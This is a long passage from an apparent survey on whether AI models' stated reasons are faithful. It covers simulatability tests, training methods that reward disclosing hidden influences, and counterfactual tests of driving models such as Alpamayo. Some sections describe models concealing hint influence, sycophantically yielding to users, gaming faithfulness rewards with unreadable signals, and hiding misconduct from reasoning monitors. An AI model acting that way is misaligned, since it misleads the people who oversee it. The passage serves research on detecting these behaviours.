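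Two language models did the same task for three explained models and gained far more, about 31 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger. They could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. A language model's improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much a person would learn.

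The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. One participant read that some American pupils are guaranteed a free or cheap school lunch and could use this to predict the next answer. Another read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

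The results also varied with the kind of follow-up question. Explanations improved people's accuracy by six points when the new question included extra facts, but lowered it by two when GPT-3.5 had written the question. With 100 predictions of each kind, differences this small could be due to chance. The variation was clearer when language models made the predictions, and the kind of question that gave the largest gain differed between the weaker and the stronger model.

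### Prediction without the cause

An explanation can help a reader predict decisions even if it names the wrong cause. Suppose the heart disease model flags every patient whose record has a certain ward code and ignores everything else, but its explanations cite chest pain. Here are 100 invented patients:

| | Ward code present (flagged) | Ward code absent (cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 45 | 5 |
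| No chest pain | 5 | 45 |

A reader who believed the explanation would predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. If she would have been right half the time by guessing, the NSG is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which is an excellent score even though the explanation is false. On the ten patients for whom chest pain and the ward code predict different decisions, she would be wrong every time, and the NSG would be −1.

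Cases taken from real data preserve such correlations, so Mayne and colleagues' method may reward explanations that name a feature correlated with the true cause instead of the cause itself. An experimenter who suspects a particular feature can choose cases that separate it from the true cause. Cases that differ too much from the original create another problem. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as the number of changed features grew. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Even if this explanation is faithful, a reader can't use it to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill without also knowing what the model believes about the bill's weight.

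Explanations may raise NSG partly by making the model's first decision look firm, which they could do without identifying its causes. Without explanations, the predictors expected the model to change its decision too often. When the decision stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a switch in 17 to 39% of cases, and explanations cut this to between 12 and 20%. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit, which it is for anyone who wants good predictions.

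The paper's control experiment tested how much any sensible explanation would help by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had made the same decision. The substitutes produced NSG of 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for the originals. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from information that an outsider could supply without access to the model's computation. The remaining tenth is better evidence that the explanations reflect something about the particular model.

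Predictors may also ignore explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of simple text classifiers, on test sets where the classifier was right exactly half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they received only the task and the category names. To reach 70%, a predictor must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, so many of the same texts must be hard for both models.

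Explanations then changed the predictions very little, whatever they contained. In a task that sorted biographies by profession, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another treated "Professor" and "Ph.D." as evidence against being a dentist. Both led to the same average score of 0.712.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" stops predictors from relying on what they know about the categories, but an explanation can then help just by revealing the names, for instance that Class_0 means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that did only this. It beat every other concept-based explanation they tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. The gain may therefore be low because the predictor didn't use a good explanation, or high because the explanation gave away the answer.

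A positive NSG still shows that the explanations contain information about how the model behaves near a given case, which a doctor needs when deciding whether to rely on the model for the next patient. It is weaker evidence that an explanation gives the true cause of the model's decision, but this evidence is stronger when the test includes cases that separate the stated cause from factors likely to be correlated with it.

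### Unexpected behavior in real conversations

Most of the tests so far use questions that researchers prepared. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead presents CHIVE, a system that finds puzzling behavior in ordinary chatbot conversations and looks for its causes. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out something unexpected. That model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses and checks how often the behavior recurs. Another model reviews the experiments.

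In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function with two parameters, called "max" and "min", that returns a random whole number. Gemma wrote that with the values 10 and 2 the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading names caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

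Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test three tools that turn a model's activations into words or lists of concepts. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if the behavior's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

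The result shows that a list of what is active in a network does not yet explain what the network did. It does not show that looking inside a model is useless. The predictor was not allowed to change the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment itself, and nobody knows how many of these edits anyone could have predicted.

### Training on explanations built from word attributions

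If experimenters can measure faithfulness, they can also try to train for it. The difficulty is that nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because they depend on how the particular model decides. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed approximate ones from the model's own behavior. Take the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative. They hid one word at a time and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer:

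influence of a word = p(answer | full sentence) − p(answer | sentence with the word hidden)

The most influential word, "hate", became the target explanation. They also made two other versions, one with the word blanked out and one with it replaced to reverse the classification ("I love waking up early"). They then trained two older models, Tulu 2 7B and 13B, to write these explanations after answering.

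An explanation passed Doi and colleagues' test if hiding or replacing the chosen word changed the model's answer. When the larger model classified the sentiment of tweets, training raised its pass rate from 14% to 26% for naming a word, from 11% to 20% for blanking one out, and from 30% to 60% for writing a counterfactual. Training on correct classifications instead did not help, so the improvement came from the explanations. They also report gains on tasks and styles of explanation not covered in training. Classification accuracy did not change significantly.

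A few combinations of task and style got worse, and most explanations that named or blanked out a word still failed. One reason is that the training targets were imperfect. Hiding the most influential word changed the answer in only about a third of cases, because a sentence often contains more than one reason for its classification.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps a predictor

Hase and Potts train on the chain-of-thought itself, and use simulatability as the reward. Their method has five steps:

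1. Prepare two versions of a question, one of them with a hint such as a professor's opinion.
2. Have the model reason and answer both versions.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the hinted question with the reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the version without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
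5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely, then repeat.

The last step minimises this loss, where p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the model gives to the successful and failed texts:

L = −R · log p(good) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad))

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning made a difference to the simulator's predictions, compared with seeing the answer alone. The method does not penalise following the hint, provided that this is explicit in the model's reasoning.

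To measure the result, Hase and Potts combined the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone:

G-mean = √(share caught × share correctly left alone)

A model that attributed every answer to the hint would score zero, because the monitor would flag every answer. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on exam questions. On a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, training increased the share of influenced answers the monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Describing the test in the prompt also helped, but training Qwen3-235B, the model where this was tried, gave a score 25 points higher.

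In one example, the user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but then argued that the act was only a minor offence. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still gave in to the user, but a reader could now see that it had.

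The models also became more open about types of hint that were not in the training, and a smaller model trained on exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. The training carried over poorly to hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favor of an answer but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. The training usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

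Hase and Potts also tried the method without hints, using related questions that a language model wrote, for example by changing "most" to "least". They kept only questions where the model's answer differed from the simulator's own, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. The improvement was only about two points. On two of the four datasets, predictions made without the reasoning also improved, so the model's answers became more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative.

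### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. One question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to help, but switch to "to take credit" if Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The explanation of the new answer earns

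r = 1 if it mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if it does neither; otherwise r = 0

The insertion changed the answer in half the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half the possible reward. The model wrote 16 explanations for each case, and training favored those that scored above their average.

Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B mentioned an insertion and whether the insertion had affected its answer. After training, the correlation, measured with a variant of Siegel and colleagues' metric, was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen when the insertions were words, and 0.66 and 0.61 when they were users' opinions. On balanced data, a correlation of 0.66 means that the model correctly mentions or omits the insertion about 83% of the time. The correlation reached 0.69 on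 datasets not used in training.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models learned to detect the influence but still left it out when asked to explain their decisions. However, the paper gives the same scores for detecting and disclosing the influence of users' opinions. This may be a copying error, so those figures need confirmation.

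The skill hardly transferred between kinds of insertion. Llama models trained on random words scored 0.18 when tested on users' opinions, which is weak but surprising given how little the two have in common. Training on opinions did not transfer to random words, and Qwen models showed no transfer in either direction. The trained explanations were also shorter, especially when they left out the insertion, so they may give a reader less information. Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether training made the models worse at the tasks.

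### Training on real behavior

Karvonen and colleagues' experiments provide more varied training material. They trained Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behavior. The larger model was trained on experiments it had run on itself, so it couldn't have learned simply by copying a stronger model. Both models improved on new conversations and on hint tests, which the training had not included. But neither clearly outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same conversations.

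They also trained the models to explain their behavior in their own words, which would be more useful because people could learn of a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. On hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at reporting whether the hint had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's accuracy did not improve. On behavior from real conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. In a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, Karvonen describes the results as weaker than he had hoped.

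### Whether models have privileged self-knowledge

A model might explain itself well because it has information about its own processing that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access. Mayne and colleagues infer this because models' own explanations outperformed substitutes by a small margin, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, in every model family they tested. The advantage persisted when the substitute came from a stronger model, and it also appeared for the Gemma models, which do not write a separate chain-of-thought that could have given them extra information.

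In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's combined her low pay, junior post, age and education. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly anticipated its new answer when given GPT-5.2's own explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

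Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own behavior and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Earlier studies also had conflicting results. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models could predict some of their own outputs better than other models could, but not whether a hint would influence their answers. Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage with hints.

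The two main results may be compatible. GPT-5.2 may associate short service with resignation, which would shape both its decisions and its explanations even if it can't observe how it reached a particular decision. Another model that sees only one decision has no information about this tendency, so its explanation is slightly worse. A model trained on thousands of Qwen's decisions can learn Qwen's tendencies, so Qwen's own explanations lose their advantage. On this reading, models have some knowledge of their own tendencies, but the evidence that they have direct insight into individual decisions is still weak.

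### Learning to satisfy the test

A training reward depends only on whether an explanation agrees with a few observable facts. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that training can produce agreement by changing a model's descriptions to fit its behavior or its behavior to fit its descriptions, and they see uses for both. But if the aim is to learn why a model makes its present decisions, changing its behavior raises the score without explaining those decisions. Hase and Potts saw signs of this on the two datasets where the answers became more predictable. Cheah and colleagues warn of a related problem in their own results: they determined which insertions mattered before training began, so some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions drifting toward those labels.

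A model could also learn a set phrase for the influences it meets in training. Training rewards a rewritten chain-of-thought that mentions following the professor, and a model can learn when such a mention is rewarded without becoming more open about anything else. Training transferred poorly to hints against an answer, and between inserted words and opinions, which suggests that this is part of what happened. It is probably not the full explanation, because reasoning also became more honest with new kinds of hints.

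When the reward depends on a simulator, a model can earn it with any text that leads the simulator to the right prediction, including a signal that people can't read. Training a selector and a predictor together creates the same incentive, as in the example of a comma that stands for a class. People can easily read the donut explanation, but researchers should still check trained explanations with people and with simulators not used in training. Cheah and colleagues checked whether their models had learned to copy large parts of the question to make sure they mentioned the insertion, and found that they had not.

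Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training reward. A high score would then stop being independent evidence of faithfulness, so developers would need other tests that were kept out of training, such as tests that use new kinds of influence or edit the model's reasoning. The danger is greatest when training penalises what a model writes instead of what it does. Researchers found in 2025 that penalising signs of misconduct in a model's reasoning can hide the misconduct without ending it. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested had no clear reason to misreport their decisions, and nobody yet knows how well a high score predicts honesty in a model that has such a reason.

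## Driving models that state their reasons

Most of the tests described so far check whether a model changes its answer. A driving model's decision is a planned path, so researchers can measure in metres how far the path moves when they edit the model's reasons or the scene in front of the car. These are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images, write text about them and output a movement. Their makers present the text as a safety feature. According to NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language*, the explanations that its Alpamayo 1.5 model writes improve safety auditing and build trust.

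### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design of NVIDIA's driving model. An image encoder converts the camera frames into a form that a language model can process. The language model takes these and a record of the car's recent motion, and writes a short explanation, such as that the car will nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. NVIDIA calls this explanation a chain of causation. A second network, the path planner, outputs an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and a formula for vehicle motion converts these into the car's positions. In road tests the whole process took 99 milliseconds.

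As with chain-of-thought, the model generates its written reasons before the planner chooses a path. But the planner also receives the images and the car's recent motion, so it can choose the same path whatever those reasons are.

Other designs connect the text to the path more or less closely. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe several:

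| Model | How it produces the path | Does the planner read the text? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | The language model writes its reasoning, then continues with codes for movements | Yes |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 | A separate planner uses the language model's internal results | Yes, along with the images |
| ORION | A separate planner uses a summary that the language model computes | Only indirectly |
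| OmniDrive | A separate planner works without the reasoning | No |

In OmniDrive, editing the text can't change the path, so the text can at best describe a decision the model reaches without it. Manalu and colleagues therefore left OmniDrive out of their experiments.

NVIDIA has since renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 and replaced it with Alpamayo 1.5, according to the model's documentation, *Alpamayo 1*. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, with 32 billion in the language model and 2 billion in the planner. The experiments below cover only the earlier models.

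### Reasons written by observers

Driving models learn to state reasons from examples written by people. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected an early set of such reasons for 6,984 dashcam videos, which contain over 77 hours of human driving. They asked crowd workers to imagine they were driving instructors and write what the driver did and why. One worker wrote that the car was moving into the left lane because the school bus in front of it was stopping. The workers explained about 26,000 actions.

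Kim and colleagues used the data to train a system with two parts, a controller that drove and a text generator that explained the driving. The controller weighted each region of the image, and regions with zero weight could not affect its output. In one version, the text generator had to use the controller's weights. In another, training penalised it for using different ones. In a third, it set its own weights, and the researchers called its output rationalisation. Tying the generator to the controller's weights generally brought its explanations closer to the human ones.

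That measures plausibility. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the human explanations were often rationalisations, since an observer rather than the driver wrote them, and that nobody could obtain a true record of the controller's reasons. Sharing the weights keeps the text generator focused on regions that could have influenced the controller, but its text can still misstate what mattered in them.

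NVIDIA collected its training data for Alpamayo-R1 more carefully, but the reasons in it are still observers' guesses about why a human driver acted. Each of the 700,000 video segments centres on a decision, such as yielding or changing lanes. Annotators list the relevant objects from the two seconds before the decision, then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did. They write a reason using only the objects on their list, which stops them from citing events that had not yet happened. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, does the same job for most of the segments.

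NVIDIA then uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that resembles the reference text, agreement between the text and the path, and a path that is safe, comfortable and close to the human driver's. To check agreement, a program converts the path into simple actions such as "steer left" and compares them with the decision in the text. The agreement reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved this agreement by 37%. A model can earn the agreement reward by making its path follow its text, or by learning to describe a path it would have chosen anyway.

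A model's paths can also improve without its stated reasons improving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 driving scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether each fitted the scene. The paths often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

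### Editing the reasons

Manalu and colleagues applied the kind of editing test described earlier to four models, AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning about a scene, changed the text in one of five ways, and had the model plan a path from the edited text and the original images. They could

- delete the text,
- replace it with meaningless filler of the same length,
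- swap in a decision from another scene, such as accelerating instead of slowing for speed bumps,
- have a language model rewrite the decision, such as nudging right instead of left, or
- negate the decision with a fixed template, for instance by stating that the path is clear instead of that the car must stop for a pedestrian.

They measured the average distance between matching points on the old path and the new one. Because any rewording might disturb a model, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

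net shift = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

Finally, they blanked the cameras to see how far the path moved when the model could no longer see. These are the average shifts in metres, with the first four columns of edits net of the paraphrase, as is the fifth:

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
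| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

DriveLM contributed 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's own dataset, 349. Each result combines three runs with different random seeds.

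AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded substantially to all three changes of meaning. Rewriting its decision moved its path by 0.639 metres, about 19% of the 3.28-metre shift caused by blanking its cameras. At the end of the path, the shift was 2.09 metres, or 23% of the shift from blanking.

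Whether 19% is a large effect depends on the edit. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its text is changed from braking steadily to a stop over 6.4 seconds to keeping its speed. If the planner followed the new text completely, the path would shift by about 11 metres on average and 32 metres at the end, far more than blanking the cameras shifted it. But changing a nudge of one metre left to one metre right would shift the path by at most two metres, even if the planner followed the edit completely. An average of 0.639 metres could therefore include nudges that the planner followed closely and stops that it mostly didn't follow.

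A planner that ignores false text can be safer. If a pedestrian is in the crosswalk and the edited text says the path is clear, the car should stop anyway. As in other editing tests, a small effect from editing the text doesn't prove that the original text was wrong.

Deleting the text moved Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The planner could evidently rely on the images and the car's motion, so the model's own reasons were mostly redundant, although a contradictory text could still change the path.

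Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a design, but Manalu and colleagues report that, of the released versions, only Alpamayo-1.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning. It also responded much more strongly to swapped and negated decisions, which suggests that this training can make a planner rely more on the text. Comparing one pair of models cannot show which of the rewards was responsible.

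### Stating left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited texts described the paths that followed them. They took the scenes in which a model stated that it would move left or right, and looked at which side its path ended on:

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
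| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoint of paths whose texts contained "left" was a centimetre from the median endpoint of those whose texts contained "right", compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

The test is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary offset, after which the car returns to its position. A car that moves left around a parked truck and comes back may end its path slightly to either side, even though its text was accurate. A gentle bend in the road could also carry it to the other side. Measuring the largest sideways movement within the lane would show whether the car made the stated nudge. Some contradictions are real, though, because Manalu and colleagues also show paths where the car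 never makes the stated movement.

AutoVLA's high score does not prove that its reasons cause its actions. The model receives a driving instruction as part of its input, and both its text and its path may simply follow that instruction. The two would then agree even if the text had no effect on the path. This would explain why the texts described the paths so well in the left/right test, while changes to their meaning barely moved the paths in the editing test.

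### Removing the object from the scene

If a model writes that it is slowing for a cyclist, a natural way to check is to erase the cyclist and run the model again. Manalu and colleagues did this for objects that the models had named. They located each object in every relevant camera frame, corrected its outline by hand, and filled in the background with an image editor, ObjectClear. Five people had rated ObjectClear the most realistic of three candidates, partly because it also removes shadows and reflections. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

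In the new texts, the models no longer wrote as if the erased objects were present. This is good evidence that their references to objects depend on what the cameras show and are not just stock phrases.

The new paths did not always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The second text was wrong about the movement. The first is also doubtful, since the model planned nearly the same path with no truck to avoid. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occurred.

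Foutter and colleagues instead used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the responses. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path was in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, and the text gave the hazard as the reason, in only 4.6%. If the two were independent, both would be appropriate in about 2.6% of cases (0.169 × 0.154).

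Foutter and colleagues also trained a planner with a reward from Pinocchio, a critic model that checks whether the scene description, justification, decision and path fit together. On ordinary driving in Germany, 61% of the planner's outputs passed every check, compared with 43% for a planner trained only on path accuracy. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.3 metres rather than 4.2. On the inserted hazards, the new planner's text and path both responded in 7.6% of cases. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but with 66 scenes it amounts to about five successes against three. None of the models had trained on generated images, which may partly explain the poor performance.

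They also acknowledge that a model could pass every Pinocchio check and still compute its path without using the text, in which case the text would be a post-hoc rationalisation.

### Which objects matter

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether driving models understand which objects in a scene affect the car. They divide visible objects into three groups:

- An active object is affecting the car now. Removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
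- A dormant object is not affecting the car but could start to within half a second, through one physically possible change.
- A distractor is visible but does neither.

At an intersection, a green light may be active because the car is proceeding in response to it. A pedestrian waiting beside the crosswalk is dormant because the car would brake if the pedestrian stepped into the road. A car parked on the far shoulder is a distractor.

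Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, and people reviewed all of them, correcting at least one item in 46% of the scenes. Chembu and colleagues used these labels to build 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also built 1,000 alternative paths that the car should take under such changes.

The evaluation covered 10 driving models and three general-purpose ones. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from NVIDIA, scored highest at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, one of four results below chance. Scores this low partly reflect formatting problems, because answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong. ORION scored zero on the multiple-choice questions, apparently for this reason.

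Across the 13 models, the correlation between path error and correct answers was only −0.1. Thirteen models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. UniDrive-VLA, for example, had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. When the question changed the scene, most models either kept nearly the same path or changed it too much. ORION's path was essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases.

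These results measure understanding more than faithfulness, because the labels describe what mattered to the human driver in the recording. If a model slows down because of a parked car and writes that reason, its explanation is faithful, but the answer is marked wrong when the label gives a different reason.

### Why two studies disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly. In a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five incompatible texts, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The model planned nearly identical paths after all five. They conclude that its reasoning is ornamental. Manalu and colleagues, however, found that changing the decision moved the model's path by up to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

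The two studies agree about deletion, which hardly affected Alpamayo-1.5 in either. They differ only on whether a contradictory text can move the path, and several differences in method could account for this:

| | Chembu and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | One | 349 |
| Data | nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore | PhysicalAI-AV, the model's native format |
| Inserted text | Five prepared rationales | Edited versions of the model's own sentence |
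| Measurement | Paths compared on a plot | Average distance in metres, net of a paraphrase |

An open road with a green light leaves little doubt about what to do, so the images may have outweighed any text. Text can influence the decision more in scenes where the right action is less obvious. A shift of 0.6 metres would also be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

Alpamayo-1.5's lack of response to the inserted text may have a technical cause. Its paths stayed bunched together even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's past motion, leaving the inserted text as the only information about the scene. A planner that ignores text in favor of images should have begun to respond to the text then, as another driving model, OpenREAD, did. The plots would look the same if the inserted text had never reached the planner. Manalu and colleagues guarded against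 this kind of problem by first inserting each model's own unedited text in the same way.

Their estimate is the better guide to how Alpamayo-1.5 usually behaves. But the single scene is a useful warning that the text may have no influence in some cases, even though its average influence is 19%.

### A model that questions its own plan

Most driving models explain a plan without examining it. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, built a model that can criticise its plan before acting on it. It works in four steps:

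1. It writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds, divided into time segments, with entries for speed, steering and lane.
2. It considers what would happen if it followed this plan, and writes a short critique.
3. It writes a revised plan.
4. It produces a path from the revised plan.

In one scene, the model detected a pedestrian crossing ahead and replaced a dangerous plan with one to slow down and wait. The model can skip the second and third steps, and after its final round of training it wrote a critique in only about 8% of cases, mostly difficult ones.

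To create the training data, Peng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model on recorded drives and looked for scenes where its path was poor but improved when they supplied the human driver's plan. For each of these scenes, a larger model compared the two plans and wrote a critique explaining why the driver's was better. The driving model therefore learned from another model's explanations of a known correct answer.

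The model plans six paths per scene. The reported error of the best one was 17.6% lower than for a model that outputs only a path (0.765 metres compared with 0.928), and the share of paths that would collide with another road user was 20.5% lower (1.94% compared with 2.44%). The path error was only 9% lower than for a model that writes a plan but no critique. All of these figures come from recorded drives, where other road users don't react to the car.

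Peng and colleagues also switched the critique off or forced the model to write one every time, which helps to show where the gains come from:

| Model | Error of the best of six paths | Average error of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 m | 1.828 m |
| Plan without critique | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| The same, with extra training on the difficult scenes | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, critique switched off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
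| Counterfactual VLA, critique when the model chooses | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, critique every time | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |

With the critique switched off, the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over the model that only plans. Extra training on the difficult scenes, without any critiques, gave almost the same result. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on difficult scenes, not from reading a critique before acting. Averaged over all six paths, the model did slightly better with its critique off, although a second round of training removed most of that difference.

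The evidence that the written plan influences the car's path is stronger. When Peng and colleagues gave the plan-only model the human driver's plan, its error fell from 0.841 to 0.483 metres, so the path depends heavily on the plan. An engineer who reads "decelerate, then wait" has good reason to expect the car to do that.

Path error and collision rates don't show whether the model's stated reason is what changed its plan. Suppose that in the pedestrian scene the car ahead was also braking, and the model revised its plan because of the brake lights. The critique would still name the pedestrian, the new path would be just as safe, and the collision rate would improve just as much. But the model might not slow down for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. Erasing the pedestrian and then the braking car from the images could distinguish this model from one that responds to pedestrians.

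Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the action, and point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful.

### Reading the text after a crash

Suppose a car with such a model hits a cyclist, and investigators recover the text and the planned path from its log. If the model wrote that the car would yield but planned a path that kept its speed, they can establish a fault from this contradiction without trusting the explanation. They would then know to examine how the model turns its decisions into paths. Foutter and colleagues found a case like this, in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to an inserted cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

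If the text mentions the cyclist, the model probably detected him, since the texts in the removal experiments stopped mentioning objects that had been erased. But NVIDIA acknowledges that models can also cite causes that are not in the scene. If the text doesn't mention the cyclist, the investigators can conclude much less. The model may have missed him, or it may have detected him and treated him as irrelevant, since NVIDIA trains its models to name only the factors behind a decision. He may also have influenced the path without being mentioned.

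The text also can't establish why the car took its path. If it reads "keep speed because the lane is clear", the planner may have kept the car's speed for another reason, and a correct text might not have prevented the crash.

To go further, the investigators would have to rerun the same version of the model on the recorded images and motion. They could then test whether the path changes when they erase the cyclist or replace the text. They would need several random seeds and a paraphrase for comparison, as in Manalu and colleagues' experiments, because a single changed path could be due to chance. They would also have to compare the planned path with the car's recorded movement, because the controller that operates the steering and brakes smooths the plan before carrying it out.

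## Medical models that state their reasons

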